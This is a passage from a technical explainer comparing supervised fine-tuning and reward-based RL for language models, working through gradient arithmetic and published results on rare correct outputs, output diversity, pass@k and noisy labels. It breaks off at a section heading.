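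Other experiments found similar declines. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) reports that during SFT on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, pass@1 keeps improving while pass@k starts to fall early. The paper addresses this by averaging the weights of checkpoints from different points in training. *When RL Fails after SFT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares 2 and 32 epochs of SFT on mathematics with a 4-billion-parameter model. The training loss fell from 0.111 to 0.002. If those are averages per token, the probability of a 100-token training solution rose from about 0.000015 to 0.82. Pass@1 on test problems barely changed, from 15.2% to 15.8%, while success over several samples fell from 30.5% to 27.0%. An earlier, undertrained checkpoint reached only 23.4% over several samples, so SFT first widened the range of problems the model could solve and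 later narrowed it.

### Why repetition sometimes helps

Memorisation does not always reduce pass@k. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained models on long written-out reasoning for a fixed 51,200 updates. Olmo3-7B solved 40.1% of hard test problems in at least one of several attempts after one epoch on 51,200 examples, and 73.7% after 32 epochs on 1,600 examples. The score was higher with repetition although the model had memorised the training set, its predictions had become more confident and its loss on held-out examples had risen.

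Part of the gain came from the model finishing more of its responses. It reached the end in only 24% of attempts after one epoch, compared with 89% after 32 epochs, and an unfinished attempt usually has no answer to mark. The study also used only 4 or 16 attempts per problem, so it did not test the range of 256 and above, where the steepest losses appeared in the MATH experiment. Extra epochs eventually hurt the smaller Qwen3-4B, which peaked at 50.7% after 16 epochs and fell to 37.6% after 128.

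NLL measures the probability a model gives to the exact wording of a recorded solution, whereas the test counts any solution that reaches the right answer. Held-out loss can therefore rise while results improve, if the model gives the recorded wording less probability but reaches the right answer more often.

SFT can also add correct reasoning paths that the base model lacked. *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (2025) counted distinct reasoning paths and found more correct ones after SFT on a base model, although many incorrect ones remained. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) compared SFT with and without reasoning on puzzles that require a sequence of moves against an opponent. SFT without reasoning clearly improved pass@16 in models of 20 and 50 million parameters. At 200 and 680 million, that gain was smaller, and SFT with reasoning gave the highest pass@16. The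 evidence that SFT harms coverage is therefore strongest for short answers, many epochs and large k, while SFT with long reasoning often increases coverage at small k.

### Narrower responses

Pass@k counts correct answers without regard to how varied they are. In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) measured variety directly. They fine-tuned six models on a general instruction dataset and checked how much each model's responses to the same prompt overlapped in wording. On a set of short instructions, Mistral-12B's overlap score rose from 12.7 to 44.5 out of 100, while the judged quality of its responses improved from 3.8 to 4.2 out of 5. All the models lost variety on both test sets, except Qwen-3-8B, which became slightly more varied on short stories.

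They attribute the loss to two causes: fine-tuning neglects rare patterns in its data, and it makes the model forget what it learned in pretraining. Mistral's overlap fell to 29.3 with a training objective that gives more weight to poorly predicted tokens, to 27.7 with the method of Li, Chen and colleagues, and to 21.2 with the two combined. These results fit their account but do not separate the causes well, because both methods also limit the model's confidence in general.

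A model can also lose variety by fitting its data correctly. If the base model writes in many ways and the fine-tuning data covers only a few, the narrower distribution minimises NLL. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 through its training stages on 15 tasks, measuring how much its responses to the same prompt differed in meaning. SFT on reasoning written by only two teacher models removed 62% of the base model's diversity. After further SFT on data from more varied sources, diversity was 38% below the base model's.

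Some of that lost diversity was worthless, because a model that makes fewer mistakes also makes fewer kinds of mistake. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct responses, 83% of the decline remained on a test of following formatting instructions, but 38% remained on a set of short programming problems.

Olmo models that went straight from the base model to RL, without SFT, kept 93% of the base model's diversity, even though RL has no comparable penalty for losing a valid response. They also changed less in other ways. On GSM8K they scored between 49% and 61%, close to the base model's 56%, while the model that went through SFT and the later stages on the two teachers' reasoning scored 93%.

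## Why does reward maximisation barely notice a lost valid output?

The expected reward for a prompt is J = Σ p(y) · r(y), which is linear in the probabilities. If a small amount of probability δ moves from response y to response y′, the expected reward changes by

δ · (r(y′) − r(y))

however rare y was to begin with. With rewards between 0 and 1, losing a response of probability p therefore costs at most p. In the three-response example, J is 0.601. Moving all of B's 0.001 to the wrong answer, C, lowers J to 0.600. Moving it to A, the common correct answer, leaves J at 0.601.

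Losing B lowers J by the same small amount even when B is the only correct response. If A were wrong too, J would be 0.001, and losing B would lower it to zero. The model would never solve a problem it used to solve occasionally, but the average over many prompts would fall only as much as if the pass rate on some other prompt had dropped from 0.601 to 0.600.

Once a model gives only correct responses, the expected reward is 1, its maximum, however the model divides its probability among them. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, describe the RLVR objective as indifferent to this division. The NLL on the example data is not:

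| p(A) | p(B) | p(C) | Expected reward | NLL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 1 | 2.85 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | infinite |

Losing B leaves J unchanged only if A and B have equal rewards. If a scorer gave A a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0.9, J would be highest with all the probability on A, and losing B would raise J slightly (by 0.0001 in the example). Learned reward models seldom give two different responses exactly the same score, so dropping the lower-scoring one usually raises J.

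### The logarithm in the policy gradient

*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) shows that the SFT and REINFORCE gradients both contain ∇log p(y). Since ∇log p = ∇p / p, both formulas multiply ∇p by 1,000 for a response with probability 0.001. Why, then, does RL not push B up as hard as SFT does?

The answer is that the model has to sample B before B can contribute anything, and it does so with probability p(B). B's average contribution per sample is

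p(B) · r(B) · ∇log p(B) = p(B) · r(B) · ∇p(B) / p(B) = r(B) · ∇p(B)

In RL, the factor of 1,000 applies to only one sample in 1,000, so it averages 1, and that average stays the same however rare B becomes. SFT draws B at a fixed rate, so nothing cancels the 1/p, and its average factor is the d/p calculated earlier, which was 50.

So the logarithm in REINFORCE comes from the method of estimating the gradient, and the quantity that training maximises does not contain one. Programmers often implement the step as a loss of −(r − b) · log p(y), where b is the baseline. This looks like a weighted NLL, but it covers only the responses that the model has just sampled, so a response that the model has stopped producing has no term in the loss.

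### The push on each logit

The next step is to find how expected reward changes with the logit z(k) of response k. The softmax rates are the same as for NLL: 1 − p(k) for the log-probability of k itself and −p(k) for every other response. Multiplying them by the reward and averaging over the model's samples gives

p(k) · r(k) − p(k) · Σ p(y) · r(y) = p(k) · (r(k) − J)

*Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR* (2026) works through the same calculation line by line. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) states the result as a lemma. The expected update to an output's logit is its probability times its advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the average.

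| Response | SFT push, d − p | RL push, p · (r − J) |
|---|---|---|
| A, correct and common | +0.350 | +0.239 |
| B, correct and rare | +0.049 | +0.0004 |
| C, wrong | −0.399 | −0.240 |

Both kinds of training push on A and C with similar strength. The push on B is about 120 times weaker under RL than under likelihood training, and it would be about 125,000 times weaker if B's probability were one in a million.

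The gap arises because the slope of expected reward is constant, whereas the 1/p slope of NLL cancels the factor p that softmax introduces.

A single sample of B does have a large effect. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) gives the update to the sampled response's logit as (1 − p) times the advantage, which is about 0.399 for B. The average effect is small because B is rarely sampled. A group of eight samples contains no B 99.2% of the time.

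An output with a probability of exactly zero gets no push, whatever its reward. Zero probability is therefore a stationary point, which an exact gradient step leaves unchanged. This is true even if the model always gives the wrong answer. If C had all the probability, J would be 0, the worst possible score, but every push would still be zero. C's would be zero because its reward equals the average, and A's and B's because their probabilities are zero. Finite logits keep a real model slightly away from this point, but the gradient close to it is tiny.

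*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result: as the probability of any one outcome approaches 1, the policy gradient shrinks in proportion to the remaining probability. In the paper's maze task, a small network earned 1 for reaching the goal, 0.4 for walking to an easily reached safe square, and 0 for hitting a wall or running out of time. When trained with either GRPO or RLOO (a form of REINFORCE that uses the average reward of the other samples as its baseline), the network got stuck within a few updates, always going to the safe square. With RLOO, this happened at every tested safe-square reward of 0.3 or more, but at a reward of 0.1 the network stopped using the square.

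The vanishing gradient probably explains why the network kept choosing the safe square better than it explains why the network started choosing it. Early in training, attempts at the maze seldom succeeded, so the safe square earned more reward on average. Trying for the goal would have earned more only later, and by then the network almost never tried. Arora and colleagues replaced expected reward with a weighted sum of the log probability of success and the log probability of avoiding an error. The gradient of this objective does not vanish when the network always chooses the safe square, and the network learned to solve mazes and to choose the safe square when it could not.

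### When rewards hardly vary

The same formula also limits a prompt's total contribution to training. The absolute values of the gradients on all the logits add up to Σ p(y) · |r(y) − J|, the average distance between a response's reward and the mean reward. This sum is never more than the standard deviation of the reward. In the example, the sum is 0.480 and the standard deviation is 0.490.

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a bound of this kind for real networks that write one token at a time:

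size of the gradient of J ≤ 6 · L · γ · STD^(2/3)

Here L is the length of the response in tokens, γ is the maximum sensitivity of the logits to the network's weights, and STD is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's own responses to the prompt. The limit does not depend on the average reward, so if nearly all the responses the model is likely to produce earn the same reward, the gradient for that prompt is close to zero whether that reward is high or low. Razin and colleagues derived a similar limit for PPO, a policy-gradient method that restricts how far each update can move the model.

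If B is the only correct response and has probability 0.001, the reward's standard deviation is 0.032 and the push on B's logit is 0.001. Suppose instead that A and B are both correct and training has eliminated C, leaving A at 0.999 and B at 0.001. Every response then earns 1, so every push is zero and B's probability doesn't change, while SFT on the example data would still push B's logit up by 0.049.

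The 2023 experiments used GPT-2 and T5-base, small models by present standards, on seven text-generation datasets. Three of the seven had many prompts where the pretrained model's rewards were low and barely varied. On NarrativeQA, which asks questions about stories, the spread of a prompt's rewards before training correlated at 0.48 with how much RL changed its average reward, compared with 0.05 for SFT.

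Poor sampling could have produced the same pattern, since a model that never samples a good response has nothing to learn from. Razin and colleagues therefore used classification tasks with few enough labels to compute the gradient exactly. They first trained each network to spread its probability over several labels per example, then rewarded a single label, which for some examples was not among those the network had learned. On these examples, RL failed to reach a high reward in a reasonable time even with exact gradients, while SFT quickly reached the maximum.

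They also proved that, for a simple linear model, training time grows at least like 1/p under RL but only like log(1/p) under SFT, where p is the initial probability of the correct label. Roughly, this is because the RL gradient on the logit is about p, and softmax multiplies it by p again, so the probability grows at a rate of p². Under SFT the gradient on the logit is close to 1, so the probability grows exponentially. Ignoring constants, a label that starts at a probability of one in a million takes a million units of time under RL and about 14 under SFT.

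Higher learning rates, higher sampling temperatures and a bonus for randomness did not solve the problem on NarrativeQA. Running SFT before RL did, raising the final training reward from 0.10 to 0.54. With only 40% of the usual SFT steps and 1% of the labelled examples, RL still reached 96% of the reward it reached after full SFT. SFT can make a good response probable enough for RL to sample and reinforce it.

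### What later work made of the theorem

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied the result to learned reward models. They proved that as the variance of the reward shrinks, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. Training can therefore be slow even when the reward model ranks every pair of responses correctly, if it gives nearly equal scores to the responses that the model being trained usually produces. A large gap in score between a common response and a very rare one adds little to the variance, because the variance weights each response by its probability.

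They tested this on Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, with several reward models and a stronger one that stood in for true human preferences. After one epoch, the gain in training reward had a 0.98 correlation with the initial reward variance. A perfectly accurate reward model whose scores were squeezed into a narrow range did worse than less accurate ones. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the imperfect reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. With longer training on imperfect rewards, the true reward leveled off sooner and sometimes fell.

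GRPO partly counteracts the shrinking gradient by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) interprets this division as an adaptive step size. With 0/1 rewards and a pass rate of P, the plain policy gradient contains the factor P(1 − P). *Goldilocks RL* (Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe, 2026) shows that the factor in GRPO is √(P(1 − P)). At a pass rate of 0.001, the division raises the factor from 0.001 to 0.032, a real gain for a hard prompt. But it scales every push on a prompt by the same number. In the example, B's push rises from 0.0004 to 0.0008 and A's push from 0.239 to 0.489, so A's is still 600 times larger.

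The division also cannot help when every response in a group earns the same reward. For a group of G samples with pass rate P, the chance of this is P^G + (1 − P)^G, which is 98% for 16 samples and a pass rate of 0.001. *EP-GRPO* (2026) examined a GRPO run on the MATH problems with groups of eight and found that rewards did not vary in 59% of 16,882 training steps. The share rose from 54% early in the run to 62% late. At a pass rate of one half, the share would have been below 1%, so many prompts must have been very easy or very hard for the model.

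Mahrooghi and colleagues respond by favouring prompts whose rewards are likely to vary most, as predicted by a small second network. On a collection of over three million mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 48.3% to 52.6%, and the model needed 49% fewer steps to match ordinary GRPO's final accuracy. The gain fits the theorem. However, the method would not help B, because the example prompt's rewards already have a standard deviation of 0.49, nearly the largest possible for 0/1 rewards, and almost all of that spread comes from the contrast between A and C.

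*RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui et al., 2026) measured gradients while training models to act over several turns, with prompts sorted into six groups by reward variance. The gradient from the reward grew steadily from the lowest-variance group to the highest, while the gradient from regularisation terms, such as a KL penalty, was about the same in all six. Regularisation therefore supplied most of the update on the prompts with the least variance.

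### Rare bad outputs

The formula p · (r − J) also gives only a weak push against an unlikely wrong answer. Suppose that the wrong answer C has a probability of 0.001 and every other answer is correct. Eliminating C would raise the expected reward by only 0.001, and the push on its logit is about −0.001. If C is absent from the data, SFT's push on it is also −0.001. Likelihood training pushes strongly on a low-probability response only when the data contain it, and that push is upwards.

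Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that a model may answer billions of queries, so even a one-in-a-million failure rate is a large risk. RL directly lowers the probability of a bad response only when the model samples it, which happens less often as the model improves. Otherwise the probability falls only indirectly, when other responses gain probability or when the model is trained on similar responses.

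Their method, RePULSe, trains a second language model to find the bad responses. Its target distribution is proportional to

p(y) · exp(−β · r(y))

which favours responses that have a low reward but that the main model might still plausibly give. Zhao and colleagues fit the second model with forward KL because they want it to cover as many kinds of bad response as possible. They then draw samples from it, reweight them to match the target more closely, and lower the main model's log-probability on them. This step, multiplied by a strength α, is added to ordinary REINFORCE training.

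Suppose C has probability 0.001 under the main model, with β = 10 and α = 0.1, which are within the range that worked well for them. C then makes up about 96% of the target distribution, and the extra push on its logit is about −0.096, roughly a hundred times the ordinary one. The push is strong because C's share of these samples is much larger than its probability under the main model, so the 1/p no longer cancels.

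Zhao and colleagues first tested RePULSe by training DistilGPT2, a very small model, to continue the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. The outputs were so short that the researchers could calculate the exact total probability of all continuations containing a word from a list made up mostly of swear words. RLOO and PPO reduced this probability quickly at first and then hardly at all. With RePULSe it kept falling and ended much lower, while the average reward was nearly the same for all the methods.

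They then trained models of 135 million and one billion parameters on 20,000 prompts, some written to provoke bad answers. RePULSe gave a better trade-off between average reward (after a KL penalty) and the rate of bad outputs, although in the smaller model the advantage appeared only when that rate was low. It also seemed to make the models harder to attack with automatically generated prompt suffixes, but that test used only ten prompts. Every method had the same number of samples, so RePULSe updated the main model half as often as the other methods.

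These results have important limits. Except in the swear-word test, the experiments counted an output as "bad" if it scored below a threshold on the same reward model used in training, so they cannot detect failures that the reward model misses. The responses were at most 100 tokens long, and strong KL penalties brought the runs close to convergence. With weaker penalties, the rival methods were still improving, and their extra updates put them well ahead.

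A comparison by Zhao and colleagues helps explain why RePULSe worked. They also tried dropping the second model and instead reweighting samples from the main model towards the same target. With unlimited samples, the two versions would give the same gradient. But training can use only a few samples per prompt, and the main model seldom produced any bad responses to reweight. The version with the second model reached low rates of bad output while losing less average reward.

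## Does the difference come from the logarithm or from the source of the samples?

SFT and ordinary RL differ in two ways at once: in where the responses come from, and in whether the objective is logarithmic or linear in their probabilities. Crossing the two choices gives four kinds of training:

| | Logarithmic score | Linear score |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed data | SFT: maximise Σ d(y) · log p(y) | "−p" loss: maximise Σ d(y) · p(y) |
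| Own samples | log-of-success RL: maximise log Σ p(y) · r(y) | ordinary RL: maximise Σ p(y) · r(y) |

The "−p" loss is SFT with −log p replaced by −p. Log-of-success RL, the method of *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, maximises the logarithm of the pass rate.

To compare all four on equal terms, suppose that B is the only correct response to a prompt and also the only one in the data. Its probability is still 0.001. With exact gradients, the push on B's logit is:

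| | Logarithmic score | Linear score |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed data | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| Own samples | 0.999 | 0.001 |

The two rows are the same because, on this prompt, the "−p" loss and the expected reward are the same function of p(B), apart from the sign, so their gradients agree on average. The logarithm accounts for the whole factor of 1,000. *On the Generalization of SFT* reaches the same conclusion starting from the SFT gradient. It rewrites that gradient as a policy gradient that rewards only an exact copy of the recorded response, with an extra weight of 1/p, and then multiplies the loss by p to cancel the weight.

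In a real run, though, a group of eight samples rarely contains B, and without it ordinary RL and log-of-success RL learn nothing from the prompt. When a group does contain B, the simplest version of log-of-success RL pushes B's logit up by 0.999, but the average over all groups is only about 0.008. SFT pushes it up by 0.999 every time because the dataset always supplies B.

So even on fixed data, a linear score is enough to remove the penalty that keeps the model from giving rare outputs near-zero probability. Sampling from the model also removes any signal about outputs the model never produces.

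### From a logarithmic to a linear score

Li and colleagues, in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, kept the data fixed and varied the score, using the family

loss = (1 − p^a) / a

At a = 1 this is 1 − p, which has the same gradient as −p. As a approaches 0, it approaches −log p. The slope of the loss in p is −p^(a−1) and softmax contributes a factor of p(1 − p), so the push on the logit of a recorded output is

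p^a · (1 − p)

This push is largest at p = a/(1 + a), which is 0 for NLL, 0.5 for a = 1 and 0.91 for a = 10. For a > 0, the loss never exceeds 1/a.

Minimising the average loss over the data gives a best distribution too. For a below 1, p(y) is proportional to d(y)^(1/(1−a)), which exaggerates the differences in frequency. In the original example, where A makes up 95% of the data and B 5%, the family behaves like this:

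| a | Highest possible loss | Push per occurrence at p = 0.001 | B's share at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (NLL) | no limit | 0.999 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.50 | 3.7% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.032 | 0.28% |
| 1 (linear) | 1 | 0.001 | 0% |

The model can keep B even when the loss has a ceiling. At a = 0.5 the loss cannot exceed 2, but its slope still becomes infinite at zero probability, so B keeps a small share. At a = 1 the slope is constant and B gets zero probability.

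Statisticians have long known that the linear score is improper. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) explains that it encourages forecasters to overstate the most likely outcomes. On the example data, a model that puts all its probability on A gets an average linear score of 0.95, higher than the 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905 for a model that matches the data.

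The gradient has the same flaw. Let S = Σ d(y) · p(y) be the average linear score, which is 0.570 for the example model. The push on the logit of response k is then

p(k) · (d(k) − S)

which is +0.228 for A, −0.0005 for B and −0.227 for C. B is in the data, and training lowers its logit anyway, because its frequency of 0.05 is below 0.570. A model that already matched the data would not stay there either, since the push on B would be −0.043. Ordinary RL treats B slightly better (+0.0004), because the checker gives B the same reward as A, whereas the data contain B much less often.

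In practice, researchers apply the linear score to each token separately, because the probability of a whole response is so small that multiplying by it would leave almost no gradient. Suppose the geometric proofs start with the word "Draw", to which the model gives probability 0.001. The linear loss cuts the size of the gradient on that token's logit from 0.999 to about 0.001. If the model predicts the later tokens of the proof quite well after "Draw", they train almost as usual.

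*On the Generalization of SFT* compared token probabilities after training with the two losses. NLL moved them all towards the training set, while the linear loss raised some and lowered others, as expected from the sign of B's push.

### Mathematics, medicine and puzzles

Although the linear score neglects rare outputs, it gives much better models on some tasks. Li and colleagues fine-tuned several base models for one pass over each of three datasets: 67,000 worked mathematics solutions, 23,000 medical reasoning examples, and 40,000 puzzles that require reading large letters drawn with keyboard characters. They chose these datasets because base models contain a lot of knowledge about mathematics, some about medicine and almost none about such puzzles. They roughly measured this knowledge by the average probability that the base model gave to the recorded tokens.

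| Task and model | Average token probability before training | Score before | NLL | −p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 20.2 | 22.7 | 36.5 |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.59 | 27.6 | 33.6 | 33.8 |
| Puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.07 | 0.0 | 35.2 | 0.0 |

The scores are average percentages over five mathematics tests and ten medical tests, and the percentage of exactly correct answers for the puzzles.

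The linear loss outperformed NLL on mathematics with all four models tested. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with NLL lowered its accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems from 6.0% to 2.7%, while the linear loss raised it to 8.8%. Li and colleagues largely followed the set-up of *On the Generalization of SFT*, which reports nearly the same averages for this model, 23.6 with NLL and 37.2 with the linear loss.

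Li and colleagues also tried NLL but skipped every token whose probability was below 0.2. This version averaged 38.2 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, slightly above the linear loss. It keeps the logarithm for most tokens and removes only the strong push on improbable ones, so that push must cause the harm.

On medicine, average scores under the two losses differed by at most 1.7 points for any model. Scores on individual tests differed much more. Llama-3.1-8B scored 13 points higher with the linear loss on the medical part of GPQA, a set of expert-level questions, and 10 points lower on one version of the MedBullets question set.

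None of the four models solved any of the puzzles after training with the linear loss. For Qwen2.5-7B, the linear loss also lowered the similarity between its answers and the correct ones from 45 to 10 on a 100-point scale, while NLL raised it to 82. The other three models solved only about 1% of the puzzles after NLL training, so NLL's large advantage comes from one model. In a broader test on low-resource languages such as Swahili and Zulu, NLL averaged 16.1 and the linear loss 11.5 with Llama-3.1-8B. With Qwen2.5-7B, the averages were 16.2 and 13.3.

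The formula for the push explains much of this pattern. The linear loss multiplies NLL's push by p. At a token probability of 0.8, this reduces the push only slightly, from 0.20 to 0.16. At 0.01, it reduces the push from 0.99 to 0.0099, and the model hardly learns from that token. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) describes the same effect using the target that each loss sets for the next step. For a recorded token, NLL's target is always 1. The linear loss's target is 2p − p², which is 0.96 for a token at 0.8 and about 0.002 for a token at 0.001.

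Varying *a* had opposite effects on the two extremes. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, accuracy on mathematics rose until *a* was about 1, then stayed level up to 10. On the puzzles, results were best at 0.1, the smallest value tried, and got rapidly worse as *a* increased towards 1.

Part of the gap on mathematics may come from how the researchers tested the models. They drew 16 answers per problem from the model's unmodified distribution and averaged the accuracy. A loss that concentrates probability on the most likely tokens improves this average by reducing random errors, even if the model's most probable answer is no better. The medical and puzzle tests always took the most probable token, which removes this advantage. Average accuracy also doesn't show whether the models trained with the linear loss stopped producing rare correct solutions, which is the drawback one would expect from an improper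 score.

### When improbable tokens are noise

The NLL gradient is largest on the tokens the model least expects. This is useful if those tokens carry something the model needs to learn. But in a worked solution to a problem the model can already solve, many of them reflect only the author's wording. The solution might open with "Observe" where the model would have written "Let" or "First", and learning to write "Observe" doesn't make the model better at mathematics.

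Suppose a 100-token solution has 90 tokens at probability 0.95 and ten at 0.05. The ten improbable tokens supply 68% of the total gradient on the logits of recorded tokens under NLL, but only 10% under the linear loss.

Li and colleagues looked for this effect by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on selected tokens. Most of NLL's deficit came from the 10% of tokens to which the base model gave the lowest probabilities. With any of three losses, training on only the 10% with the highest probabilities worked better than NLL on all tokens, even though those tokens leave very little to learn. This suggests that fine-tuning on these problems mostly brings out abilities the base model already has, and that NLL partly disrupts them.

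They also ran a more direct test by adding wrong labels to OpenBookQA, a set of science questions with four options:

| Model | Before training | Clean labels: NLL | Clean labels: −p | Noisy labels: NLL | Noisy labels: −p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82 | 95.0 | 93.4 | 27.0 | 91.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81 | 91.0 | 86.2 | 27.2 | 85.0 |

NLL gave higher accuracy on clean labels but fell almost to chance on noisy ones, while accuracy with the linear loss fell by less than two points. The theory predicts the direction of this difference, but its size is surprising because Li and colleagues describe the noise as small. A model that copied a dataset with, say, 10% random errors would still give the right answer the highest probability, so something beyond faithful copying must have gone wrong in the NLL runs.

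The linear score's resistance to random errors has a simple proof, which researchers on image classification worked out before language models became the main concern. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, use it to motivate the same family of losses that Li and colleagues later studied. With c possible labels, the linear losses 1 − p for all the labels add up to c − 1, whatever the model predicts. If a share η of the labels is wrong, and the errors fall evenly on the other labels, the expected loss is

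(1 − ηc/(c − 1)) · (1 − p(true label)) + η

As long as η is below (c − 1)/c, the factor in front is positive, so the same model is best with and without the errors. NLL lacks this property. If a quarter of the labels on a four-option question are wrong, NLL is lowest when the model gives the right option a probability of 0.75 and each wrong option about 0.08.

Zhang and Sabuncu also found that this robustness comes with much slower training. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, a network trained from scratch with the linear loss reached at most 38.3% accuracy in 2,000 passes over the data, while one trained with NLL reached 39.9% after seven. A new network gives each class a probability of about 0.01, so the linear loss starts with gradients about a hundred times smaller than NLL's. A pretrained model is in much the same position on the puzzles. Zhang and Sabuncu compromised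 by setting a between 0 and 1.

The theory of Li and colleagues also depends on noise. In a simplified setting, they prove that the linear loss initially reduces a strong model's errors faster than NLL does, but only if a large enough share of the recorded tokens is wrong. On correct tokens, NLL's larger gradient helps even a strong model. So the theorem doesn't imply that a strong model should ignore improbable tokens in general. If the data are clean, those tokens may come from rare valid responses that a developer wants to keep.

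*Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) points out that a token's probability isn't enough to tell which kind it is, and describes several later methods. ProFit skips low-probability tokens to avoid overfitting to a single reference response. EAFT also considers the entropy of the model's prediction, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. It weakens the push towards a token when the model confidently expected something else, but not when the token is improbable only because many continuations are plausible. However, a model can be confident and wrong, and EAFT would then weaken a correction the model needs.

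*Which Tokens Should SFT Actually Learn?* (2026) compares the linear loss with focal loss, an older method that gives extra weight to improbable tokens, and proposes a third method that concentrates on tokens in between. It selects these tokens by the gap between the recorded token's logit and that of its strongest competitor. This method would do little for a rare valid response whose first token has a logit far below that of its strongest competitor.

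### From fixed data to the model's own samples

Now suppose the score stays linear but the responses come from the model. B is again the only correct response, this time with a probability of one in a million. The average push on its logit is 0.000001 whether the responses come from the data or the model, but an RL run that draws 100,000 samples for this prompt has a 90% chance of never drawing B.

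This makes little practical difference to B itself, because neither kind of training would bring its probability back up, but it does affect what a developer can do next. If B is in the dataset, switching to NLL gives it a push of almost 1 on the next step, whereas if the model trains on its own samples, changing the score has no effect until the model happens to produce B.

Fixed data also train the model on what follows an improbable token. Suppose the model gives the first token of a geometric proof a probability of 0.001 and each later token 0.5. The linear loss pushes each later token by 0.25 every time the proof appears in the data. In RL, the model almost never samples the first token, so it gets almost no training on the rest.

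Training on the model's own samples has an advantage when the dataset is incomplete. If only A is in the data, every loss in the family lowers B's logit, as NLL does. Ordinary RL still raises it slightly because the checker accepts B, which is information the dataset lacks. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that sampling from the model cannot create information. They study RL with a reward model learned from human preferences, where even the reward adds no information beyond the preference data. RL still works better in that setting, and the explanation they find best supported is that judging responses is often easier to learn than writing them, so RL has fewer candidate models to search through.

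*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) compares many ways to fine-tune on preferences. It reports that training on the model's own samples was especially useful when the best responses were improbable under the initial model, which at first seems to contradict the arithmetic for B. The paper also separates the use of own samples from a "negative gradient", which lowers the probability of bad responses and which some methods apply to fixed data. Both helped, and combining them helped more than using either alone.

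This is probably because their rewards were graded. If a somewhat better response earns a somewhat higher reward, training can make that response common, then sample still better ones from the updated model, and so gradually approach the best responses. A checker that returns 1 for B and 0 for everything else doesn't reward these intermediate improvements.

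## What happens to a rare correct answer during a reward-training run?

The pushes worked out so far are for a single step. A training run takes hundreds or thousands of steps, and each one changes the probabilities that determine the next push. During a run, a rare correct answer can lose out even when the gradient is exact, because the gradient favours responses that are already common. Real training makes this worse by estimating the gradient from a few samples, which usually miss the rare answer. The two problems have different remedies, so this section covers exact gradients first, then sampling.

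### Two correct answers, one of them common

If responses A and B earn the same reward r, the difference between the pushes on their logits is

p(A) · (r − J) − p(B) · (r − J) = (p(A) − p(B)) · (r − J)

This is positive as long as A is likelier than B and the model still sometimes gives a worse response. Every step therefore increases the ratio of A's probability to B's. In the three-response example, exact gradient steps of size 1 give:

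| Step | p(A) | p(B) | p(C) | A's probability divided by B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.00100 | 0.399 | 600 |
| 1 | 0.708 | 0.00093 | 0.291 | 762 |
| 2 | 0.785 | 0.00084 | 0.214 | 936 |
| 3 | 0.836 | 0.00076 | 0.163 | 1,107 |
| 4 | 0.870 | 0.00069 | 0.129 | 1,269 |

B is correct and its logit rises at every step, but its probability falls because A's logit rises much faster. After about 50 steps, C's probability is down to 1% and B's to 0.02%, a fifth of its starting value.

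B recovered from a similar early dip under SFT, but it never recovers under reward training. The pushes on the three logits always add up to zero and the push on B is negligible, so A's logit rises by almost exactly as much as C's falls. The gap between A's and B's logits therefore grows half as fast as the gap between A's and C's, and each time C becomes a hundred times rarer, B becomes about ten times rarer. B's decline keeps slowing, but it would stop only if C's probability were exactly zero, which finite logits do not allow.

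If C had started above one half, B's probability would have risen at first, because B would have gained some of the probability that C lost. A would still have gained proportionally more.

In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) compared REINFORCE with likelihood training on a toy problem with 50 possible actions, two of them correct. When the starting distribution was very uneven, REINFORCE favoured the more likely correct action, while likelihood training mostly raised the probability of the less likely one. After ten steps, likelihood training had made the two correct actions equally probable, which is the optimum here because its objective gave both the same weight.

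### The best answer can vanish while the reward rises

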